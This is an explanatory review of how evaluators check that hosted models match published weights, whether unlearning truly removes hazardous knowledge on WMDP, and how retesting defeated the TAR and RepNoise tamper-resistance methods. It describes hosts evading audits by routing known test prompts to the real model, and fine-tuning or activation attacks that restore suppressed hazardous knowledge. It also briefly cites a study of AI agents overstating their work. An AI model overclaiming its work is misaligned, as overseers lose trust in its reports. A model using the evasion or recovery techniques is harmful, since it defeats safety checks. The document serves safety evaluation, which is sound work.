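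The choice of host can change a model's score substantially. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that overstate their work, the same DeepSeek model scored 61% on one measure when Baidu hosted it and 42% when Novita did. With only 50 runs per host, chance could explain some of that gap.

### The two-sample test

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that needs only the text a host returns. Single replies vary by chance, so the test compares two collections of replies to check whether both could have come from the same source.

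The auditor first picks a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 snippets of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The auditor then collects replies from the reference weights and from the host with the same settings, an average of 10 per prompt from each, or 250 from each in total. The next step is to measure how far apart the two collections are, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

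MMD(P, Q) = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(z, w)]

P is the reference model's distribution, meaning the probability of every possible pair of prompt and reply, and Q is the host's. The pairs z and z′ are independent draws from P, and w and w′ are independent draws from Q. E stands for the average over such draws. The function k scores how similar two pairs are. If their prompts differ, k is 0. If the prompts are the same and the replies are y and y′, then

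k = Σ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}, summed over i = 1, …, L

where yᵢ is the token at position i, L is the maximum length of a reply, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. So k counts the positions at which two replies have the same token.

The first two terms of the MMD measure how similar replies are within each collection, and the third measures how similar they are between the two collections. If the host runs the reference model, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

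Suppose there is one prompt with a one-word reply. The reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the host's model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two reference replies match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two hosted replies match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A reference reply and a hosted reply match with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

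With only 250 replies from each side, the MMD estimate will rarely be exactly zero, even for an honest host. To find out how large it gets by chance, Gao and colleagues drew both collections from the reference model 1,000 times and computed the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of those 1,000 results at least as large as the one observed for the host. If it falls below a threshold set in advance, 5% in their simulations, the auditor concludes that the two distributions differ. An auditor who can't collect that many reference replies can instead shuffle the existing replies between the two collections.

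Because k compares each position separately, the test can miss differences in how words are combined. A model that writes "black cat" half the time and "white dog" the other half has the same word frequencies at each position as one that splits evenly between "black dog" and "white cat", so their MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accepted this because stricter comparisons need far more data. Two long replies are almost never identical, so a test that counts only exact matches would have almost none to count in a small sample.

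### What the test can detect, and what it found

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Gao and colleagues measured it on models they had altered by compressing the weights or by adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). The median power was 77.4% with an average of 10 replies per prompt, but power varied widely. The test detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 70B every time, but an 8-bit copy of the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm.

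The test was better at detecting fine-tuning. After 42 training steps on computer code, Llama-3 8B's writing about Wikipedia topics had already changed enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time. The test might therefore detect a host that still serves the version from before a safety fix, even with harmless prompts.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one model as offered by one host, covering four Llama models and nine hosts. Meta's weights at full precision and at 16 bits both counted as faithful, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. They also lowered the p-value limit to 1%. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

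Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. That doesn't mean Perplexity had swapped in another model, because the hosted model's replies were less varied than the reference model's, and a lower temperature setting could also cause that.

Passing isn't conclusive either. Together AI passed every test even though it disclosed using quantization, which is likely to alter the output. Only one other host disclosed a change likely to do so. (The paper declares that Liang co-founded Together AI.) These results cover hosts and models from two years ago, so they are weak evidence of what the same companies serve today.

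### Mixed traffic, hidden prompts and a mislabeled model

Later work found that these tests can both miss substitutions and raise false alarms. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied hosts that try to avoid detection. When a simulated host sent only a fifth of its requests to an 8-bit copy, the MMD test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. A host could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Ordinary benchmarks were even less useful. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

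In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about false alarms. They changed only the system prompts of five small models, in one case to a single blank space, and kept the weights the same. The MMD test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 comparisons. Their own test, which raised one false alarm in 15, offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to send an email, and records which one it picks. These choices come from training and change less with the prompt.

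A test that ignores the system prompt is not enough for a safety evaluation. When Wang and colleagues added a safety policy to the system prompts of six models, their test correctly reported that all six had unchanged weights. But a safety policy can change how often a model refuses, so a harm score from a host that adds one would partly measure the host's prompt.

An evaluator can use the bill to detect a hidden prompt. Hosts charge by the token, so if a host counts more input tokens than the evaluator's message and the model's official template account for, something has added text. Wang and colleagues compared these counts for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts, and found that 44% departed from the official template. Most of the departures they list in detail are tiny, often a single token, so the 44% figure doesn't show how many endpoints add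 hidden safety prompts.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". It compared 96 endpoints on OpenRouter with profiles of 94 models, and 92 endpoints were closest to the model they were listed as. One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was closest to Google's Gemma 4. It also gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three tries, and its token counts matched Gemma 4's exactly. Parikh reported this to the host, which replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release but didn't address the token counts. Within a week of the report, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

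One of the other three mismatches looked like the right model with its reasoning switched off. Parikh could not resolve the remaining two, one of which involved the developer's own service.

Parikh's rate of 4 mismatches in 96 is much lower than 11 in 31, but his test was easier to pass, because a compressed or heavily prompted Llama is still closer to Llama than to any other model. When he compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on facts at the edge of their knowledge, flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. The three studies used different hosts, models and definitions of a difference, so the figures don't show whether hosting has become more faithful since 2024.

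### A developer checks its vendors

Moonshot AI had a commercial reason to check how vendors ran its Kimi models, because users blamed the models for the vendors' mistakes. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), some vendors' versions of Kimi K2 had only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference in how they called tools. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd benchmark scores users had reported, and that other differences were widespread among vendors.

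Moonshot responded with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks released alongside Kimi K2.6. The first confirms that the vendor enforces the right settings, and the others test reading text in images, understanding images, long mathematical answers, tool calls, and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. This costs far more than a one-dollar MMD audit, but it can also show a vendor what has gone wrong.

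The problem may lie in the chat template rather than the weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running Kimi K2 on the vLLM serving software, recommends copies of the model with an updated chat template.

None of the six checks measures refusals or harmful answers, so a vendor could pass them all while running a safety filter that doesn't affect ordinary requests. The tool-call check also uses Moonshot's own service as its baseline, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, so it tests whether a vendor's service behaves like Moonshot's rather than like the weights alone.

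### Hashes and signatures

Someone who downloads the weights can check them much more directly. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A model usually consists of many files, so the method described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists each file's path and hash in a manifest. If every hash matches, the evaluator has exactly the files the manifest describes. The check takes only as long as a computer needs to read the files.

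A hash posted next to the download lets users detect a damaged file, but an intruder who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature lets users detect that replacement because it ties the hashes to the signer's identity. The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has a free tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version in April 2025, after work by Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The developer signs the model with one command and the user verifies it with another. Sigstore, one of the signing systems the tool supports, also records signatures in a public log that anyone can audit.

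A valid signature proves that the named signer approved these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. Google (2025) adds the condition that the training infrastructure was not compromised, because a developer can unknowingly sign a model that someone has already tampered with. The signature also covers only stored files, so a host can display a valid signature while running different weights. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that the signature doesn't extend to a model's outputs.

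### Linking an answer to the weights

A host's replies can differ from those of a local copy even when both run the same weights, so a mismatch does not prove that the weights differ. Processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they handle at once. A tiny difference can change one token, which then changes everything after it. Cai and colleagues compared hosted and local replies to 100 questions, using two models with the randomness turned off, and found no exact matches.

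Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by checking one token at a time. They feed the host's finished reply into a trusted copy of the model and check which token the copy would have chosen at each position, given the same preceding text and random seed. When the host is honest, more than 98% of tokens match. At 98%, a 300-token reply would match in full only about once in 400 tries, which fits what Cai and colleagues saw. About 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost without error. An evaluator can use the method on an uncooperative host by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a shared seed.

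Replay requires a trusted copy of the model. An evaluator who has one could run the safety test on it directly, so replay is most useful for checking hosted results that someone else has already published.

Attested hardware removes the need for a copy but requires the host's cooperation. The host runs the model in an isolated zone of the processor, which the host's other software cannot read or change. The hardware measures the code and weights loaded there and signs the result, which the user compares with the published hashes. Recent NVIDIA processors support this. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced Llama-3 8B's throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the proof covers only the isolated zone, not, for example, a filter that screens questions before they enter it.

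A host can use a cryptographic proof to show, without special hardware, that a particular output follows from particular weights, and anyone can verify the proof. Generating these proofs is still too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, or about six days for a 200-token answer.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a framework that takes less work because the auditor checks only some requests, on the grounds that a host saves money only if it cheats on a sizable share of them. That reasoning is sound for a host that wants to cut costs, but it is weaker for safety, because a host could treat only harmful requests differently even if doing so saved nothing, and those requests may be a very small share of traffic.

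All of these methods compare something with a reference, which may be unsafe. A developer can sign a model that helps with every harmful request, and a host can prove that a dangerous answer came from that model.

### When the hosted and local scores disagree

In an invented example, a developer publishes a model with a signed hash. An evaluator sends 500 harmful requests to a commercial host, and the model complies with 12% of them. The evaluator then downloads the file, confirms that its hash matches the developer's, and runs the same requests locally. This time the model complies with 30%.

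The gap between 30% and 12% is about seven standard errors, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. The 30% result applies to the published file under the evaluator's settings, because the hash identifies the file used in that run. It is wrong to quote the 12% result as the safety of the download, since it was measured on the host's service.

A system prompt, a filter or a different temperature could each lower the score even if the host runs the published weights. The error may also be in the local run, since the hash confirms which file the evaluator loaded but not that the evaluator used the right chat template.

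| Further finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The host bills 60 more input tokens per request than the official template needs | An added system prompt or a different template |
| The host's wording differs from the local model's, but its choice of tools doesn't | The same weights with an added prompt |
| The host marks some replies as stopped by a content filter | A filter outside the weights |
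| The local score falls to 12% with the official template | A mistake in the first local run |

If the scores were reversed, with 30% on the host and 12% locally, the published file would look safer than the service. The host might be running an older version, or a compressed copy with weaker refusals. The developer's claim about the file could still be true, and the complaint should go to the host.

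If the hash doesn't match, the evaluator has a different file, perhaps an earlier release or an altered copy. They then can't draw any certain conclusion about the published weights from either score, even if both are 12%.

Matching scores with a matching hash are more reassuring, but they don't prove that the host runs the file. A less safe model behind a good filter could also score 12%. The evaluator can report the download's score without ruling that out, because that score comes from the local run.

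## Unlearning on the WMDP benchmark: was the knowledge removed or only hidden?

An evaluator who has checked a file's hash knows exactly which weights they are testing, but a low harm score on those weights doesn't show whether the dangerous knowledge was removed or only hidden. Researchers have studied this problem mostly through unlearning, relying heavily on the WMDP benchmark.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A public exam on building weapons would be dangerous, so the questions cover material close to the real hazard, such as an earlier step or a single component. The team held back 122 biology questions that experts considered too sensitive to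 publish. One model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using WMDP as a proxy, at least for biology. A high score doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon, because that takes more than separate facts.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method along with the benchmark, called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). As a model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and its usual activations for everything else. The training minimizes a loss with two parts:

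L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over hazardous texts of (1/n) Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over ordinary texts of (1/n) Σₜ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the activation vector at token t in one chosen layer, h₀(t) is the activation vector at the same point in an untouched copy of the model, and n is the number of tokens in the text. Double bars denote the length of a vector. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c sets how far training pushes the activations in that direction.

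L_forget is small when every token of hazardous text produces roughly the same vector, c·u, which gives later layers little information about the content. L_retain is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before unlearning. α sets how much L_retain counts, and Li and colleagues used 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. Their hazardous texts were biology papers and cybersecurity material from GitHub, and their ordinary text came from Wikipedia. RMU doesn't train on the WMDP questions.

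| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell most of the way to chance, while the average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely dropped. But Zephyr-7B became much worse at introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need, and the MMLU average obscures this loss.

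### What a low score leaves open

These scores come from running the weights alone, so a filter or system prompt can't explain the drop. But refusal training can lower a score just as much.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can score low on WMDP even when nobody has tried to remove its knowledge. They gave Zephyr-7B refusal training on hazardous questions instead of unlearning. They scored whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most likely, so a refusal didn't automatically count as a wrong answer. The model still got only 27.9% on WMDP biology, slightly less than the 29.9% they measured for RMU.

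Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the hazardous cybersecurity texts after RMU restored the model's score. They had designed RMU for closed models, whose users can't alter the weights freely, and said that it didn't prevent this kind of recovery. Their result can't show whether the knowledge had survived RMU, because the fine-tuning texts may have taught it again.

Łucki and colleagues largely avoided that difficulty by fine-tuning on only ten examples from texts that excluded the hazardous material. The RMU model's score rose to 61.6% and the refusal-trained model's to 57.0%, compared with 64.4% for the original Zephyr-7B. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the model after unlearning.

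A method can be called "unlearning" without changing the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that covers thirteen methods, distinguishes those that update the weights from those that act only while the model is running, for example by corrupting the input. A developer that used a method of the second kind could truthfully announce that it had applied unlearning and then publish the same weights as before.

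### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that separates recovering knowledge from teaching it again. The test requires facts that don't help in guessing one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help someone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

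Many WMDP questions overlap or test skills rather than facts, so Deeb and Roger cut the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785. They split these at random into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all five. Then they retrained the model on four of the groups (628 facts) and tested it on the remaining 157.

If unlearning had removed the 157 facts, retraining on the other 628 could not bring them back. But if it had only trained the model to avoid producing facts of this kind, practice in producing 628 of them might undo the habit for all 785. To measure this, Deeb and Roger calculated a recovery rate:

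Recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on the 157 facts after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model on the same facts after the same retraining)

The original model gets the retraining too, so practice with the question format can't explain a high rate.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One of the other two trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well, and the second trains it on wrong answers. Among versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other subjects, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for facts from the model's original training, including those in WMDP. When they strengthened RMU on a set of historical dates until accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back many of the dates.

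If the original model answers 110 of the 157 test questions correctly after retraining (an invented figure), a recovery rate of 88% means that a model that should have lost those facts answers about 97 correctly. Guessing would give about 39. The rate somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. Subtracting 39 from both scores leaves 58 of 71, or about 82%.

The test works only if the facts are independent. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up birthdays for fictional people and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing, and reporting the best of several runs would raise that figure a little. They couldn't run the same check on WMDP because the model already knew much of the material, so they relied on aggressive filtering and on reading the most similar remaining pairs.

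The one exception to the high recovery rates came when Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, which is close to guessing if the model had known nearly all the birthdays before unlearning. (An early draft reported that these birthdays were recoverable too, but the result changed after a reviewer's question led the researchers to find and fix duplicate names in the data.) A method can therefore work well on facts that researchers have just taught a model and fail on facts from its original training, where most of its dangerous knowledge comes from.

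Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress the birthdays, so the layers that had learned them didn't change during suppression. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. The test also can't cover skills, because nobody can divide the ability to write code into independent facts. This is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where much of the danger comes from what a model can do rather than what it can recall.

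### Eight methods and sixteen training steps

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to recover the biology knowledge with eleven techniques, five that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's activations or weights. For four of the unlearning methods, the table shows the highest WMDP biology score from each group of techniques.

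| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt technique | Best model alteration | Conversation quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting scored highest, 0.96 out of 1, on a measure that rewards a low WMDP score and penalizes lost general ability. Prompting hardly changed the model's WMDP score, so someone testing it through a hosted service would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But after the model was altered, it scored nearly as well on WMDP as the original.

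These tests used at most 16 fine-tuning steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of the training text came from WMDP's own collection of biology papers, so these tests don't rule out reteaching as well as Deeb and Roger's does. But a model can learn very little of a subject from scratch in one step.

The exception was TAR, a method designed to resist modification, but the TAR model was poor at writing fluent text. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about whether a useful model could resist the same treatment.

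### Two models with the same outputs

Unlearning methods often aim for a model that responds as if it had never seen the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether achieving this almost perfectly would be enough to remove the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English only. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable.

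When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Its weights had kept something useful for Korean that comparing outputs would not have revealed. The researchers also had a model that started with random weights copy the same outputs, and it then learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had only seen English.

This suggests a way to make unlearning last: apply it to a model and then train a blank model on the unlearned model's outputs. That is a form of distillation, the technique DeepSeek used to make its smaller R1 models. Training a blank model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

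W_start = (1 − α)·W + α·β·N

In this formula, W is the unlearned weights, N is random noise and β is the scale of the noise. The number α, unrelated to the α in RMU, sets the amount of damage. At α = 0 the copy is intact, and at α = 1 and β = 1 it is a blank model. More damage made the result more resistant to relearning, but the repair then took more compute. On the small language and arithmetic models, the strongest setting matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much compute.

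The results on WMDP were less impressive. Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. With α = 0.25, the model relearned hazardous material more slowly, but its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, the setting they used for comparisons on the small models, the score fell to 25%, no better than guessing. They repaired the model using only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train it, and they expect that a developer with more computing power could do better. This is plausible, but their experiments don't show it for a large model.

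### Which methods survive in 2026

Some newer methods do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran it on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 57.6% on their WMDP cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, but retraining raised it back to 54.6%. Their best combination of methods lowered it to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%. After retraining, the RMU model had about 91% of the original model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing, while the best combination's model had about 20%. The best combination lowered the MMLU score only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7%.

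Xiao and colleagues explain the difference through the geometry of activations, which vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along many others. Most unlearning methods mainly change activations along the high-variance directions, and retraining easily reverses those changes, often by more than 90%. They derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses in direction k:

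share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σₖ²·T)

Here σₖ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant (not the one in RMU). If c·σₖ²·T equals 3 for some direction, retraining reverses about 95% of the change in that direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses about 3%.

Their own technique, MCU, therefore pushes the change into low-variance directions. Used alone, it lowered one method's score after retraining only from 55.8% to 52.0%. An earlier technique, CIR, lowered it to 37.2%, and the two together gave the 31.6%. The formula also implies that more retraining steps reverse more of the change, so the result holds for the amount of retraining they tested. However, they argue that even unlimited retraining could not reliably rebuild what was lost in the low-variance directions.

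*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports another method that resists relearning on WMDP biology. For comparison, it also reports retraining a Zephyr-7B model that had been unlearned with NPO, a standard method. Accuracy rose from 26% to 51% after three passes through the training examples, and to 63% when the number of examples increased to 60. The examples came from the removed material, so some of the gain could be new learning, though 60 examples could hardly teach most of what the benchmark covers.

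Resisting attacks that don't involve retraining doesn't settle whether the knowledge was removed. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that withstood two such attacks, compression of the weights and a prompt-based attack that restored knowledge of news articles after RMU. But under the prompt-based attack, the KUDA model scored lower than a model retrained without the articles, which may mean that it still has the knowledge and is suppressing it.

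In all of these 2026 studies, the people who proposed a method also tested it, so they had more reason to tune it well than to look for a modification that defeats it.

### What probes can find

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an answer from a model's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer of their RMU models on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers took this as a sign that RMU did more than mask the knowledge.

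Later results show that this conclusion was too strong. Łucki and colleagues also probed each layer of the RMU model for the answers and got at most 31.8%. Yet they restored the model's score to 64.7% by intervening in its activations without changing any weights, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. RMU disrupts the activations in an early layer, so later layers lack the input they need to retrieve the knowledge, and the probe finds nothing.

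A probe that finds the answers shows that the knowledge is still there, but a probe can also miss knowledge that remains. Probes are more useful for testing methods that act close to the output. On the refusal-trained model, the same layer-by-layer reading got 48.2%. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that existing unlearning methods often stop the final stage from using sensitive information that the earlier activations still contain. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares a model's internal representations before and after unlearning, because accuracy can collapse while the representations stay intact.

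*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in many chat models depends on a small, identifiable part of their internal activity. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal involve different parts.

### What a weight comparison can prove

Anyone who has both files can subtract the old weights from the new ones. If W₀ and W₁ are the weights of one layer before and after the fix, the relative size of the change is ‖W₁ − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖. This calculation shows where the weights differ and by how much, whereas hashes show only whether the files differ. If the result is zero in every layer, the developer has published the same weights again, and any improvement must come from elsewhere, most likely the application layer.

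RMU's change would appear in only three layers, because the method updates no others. Li and colleagues themselves suspected for this reason that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it. Łucki and colleagues traced its effect to an even smaller part of the model, about 0.9% of the weights, compared with 2.4% for their refusal training. Such a concentrated change is a warning sign because it leaves any knowledge stored in the rest of the model untouched.

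A large change in the weights doesn't show that the knowledge was removed either. Fine-tuning a model on recipes also changes its weights. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can change most of the numbers in that layer without changing any of the model's answers. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones would then give a large difference even though no knowledge was removed.

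A weight difference can therefore prove that a developer changed the published model, but it doesn't show which weights store hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model had new weights and almost the same outputs as a model that had never been trained on Korean. Only further training on Korean revealed that it had kept knowledge of the language.

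## TAR and RepNoise: claims of tamper resistance tested again

Unlike RMU, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) and RepNoise (representation noising), both from 2024, were designed to withstand fine-tuning. They alter a model's weights before release so that later fine-tuning won't bring back dangerous knowledge or harmful answers. Their developers reported strong results and published the defended models, so other researchers could repeat the tests.

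### TAR: training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage method. The first stage applies an ordinary unlearning method similar to RMU. The second uses two nested loops to make the unlearning harder to reverse.

The inner loop simulates an attacker by fine-tuning a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps on data that might restore the knowledge. The outer loop measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the original weights to make the same attack less effective. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times with different simulated attacks.

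If W is the original weights and a(W) the weights after an attack a, TAR minimizes

λ · (average of L_TR(a(W)) over the simulated attacks) + L_retain(W)

L_TR is low when the attacked copy still lacks knowledge of the hazardous subject. L_retain is low when the original model handles ordinary text as well as before, with similar activations. λ sets the balance between the two and was 4 for biology.

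The results depend heavily on how L_TR measures ignorance. Tamirisa and colleagues first rewarded bad predictions of hazardous text, but the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding uncertainty, meaning that the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over the possible next words, worked better. With that measure, training eventually held back the simulated attack at every step.

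The formula averages over attacks that the developer thought to simulate, but a durability claim covers every modification in a stated set. TAR therefore has no guarantee against attacks unlike the simulated ones, and only testing can show how far its protection extends.

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, after tests with 28 attacks. A later revision claims resistance to hundreds of steps. The table shows the revised results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, excluding the questions related to each hazardous subject.

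| WMDP subject | No defense | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | MMLU, no defense → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept scores on hazardous questions much closer to the 25% expected from guessing, but it lowered the model's general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, was less effective. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

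### RepNoise: removing the information from every layer

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from the observation that safety training often leaves harmful abilities in place and routes around them. They wanted to remove the information that a model would need to relearn those abilities. Their training loss has three parts:

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

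L_harmless is the model's prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves ordinary abilities. L_harmful is the error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training increases it. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. Rosati and colleagues calculated it with the maximum mean discrepancy, which can also be used to test whether a commercial host's replies differ from those of the published weights. α and β set how much the last two terms count.

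RepNoise's protection came mostly from its noise term. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights). They then scored the models' replies for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.72 to 0.74. RepNoise without the noise term scored 0.70 to 0.77, so it gave no real protection. The full RepNoise model scored 0.12 or 0.13.

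RMU changes three layers of a model, but RepNoise needs to change many more. When Rosati and colleagues left the ten earliest layers untouched, the defended model became as harmful after fine-tuning as an undefended one.

Unlike TAR, RepNoise barely reduced the model's general ability. The MMLU score fell from 0.46 to 0.45, and users could still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks such as turning data into sentences. But Rosati and colleagues warned that higher learning rates or more data could defeat the method. It also failed when the attack used harmful examples from a different collection than the defense did, which is a serious weakness because an attacker can choose any collection.

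### Small changes that reversed the results

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on the published models. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which the TAR and RepNoise teams had claimed their methods could resist, and discussed their setup with both teams.

Qi and colleagues first changed the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the training examples. The original RepNoise test used a fixed order, so repeating it always gave the same result. When they shuffled the examples and ran each test five times, the published scores fell within the range of their results. But at the two higher learning rates, the worst run left the model almost as harmful as undefended Llama-2.

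The same thing happened with TAR. In the original results, two of three fine-tuning runs failed completely, and the third brought the biology score back to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each one five times, the best of the five exceeded 60% in every case.

They then replaced each team's own training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. With the same data and main settings, fine-tuning succeeded more often against both defenses. The RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the undefended one. For TAR, a modest change to how the learning rate varies during training turned an attack that sometimes failed into one that consistently recovered most of the biology score.

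The first published TAR model's score on hazardous biology questions also rose from about 25% to more than 45% without any fine-tuning. The testers only put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, instead of checking which answer letter the model rated most likely. Tamirisa and colleagues' second version fixed this problem, but it also responded badly to harmless biology questions.

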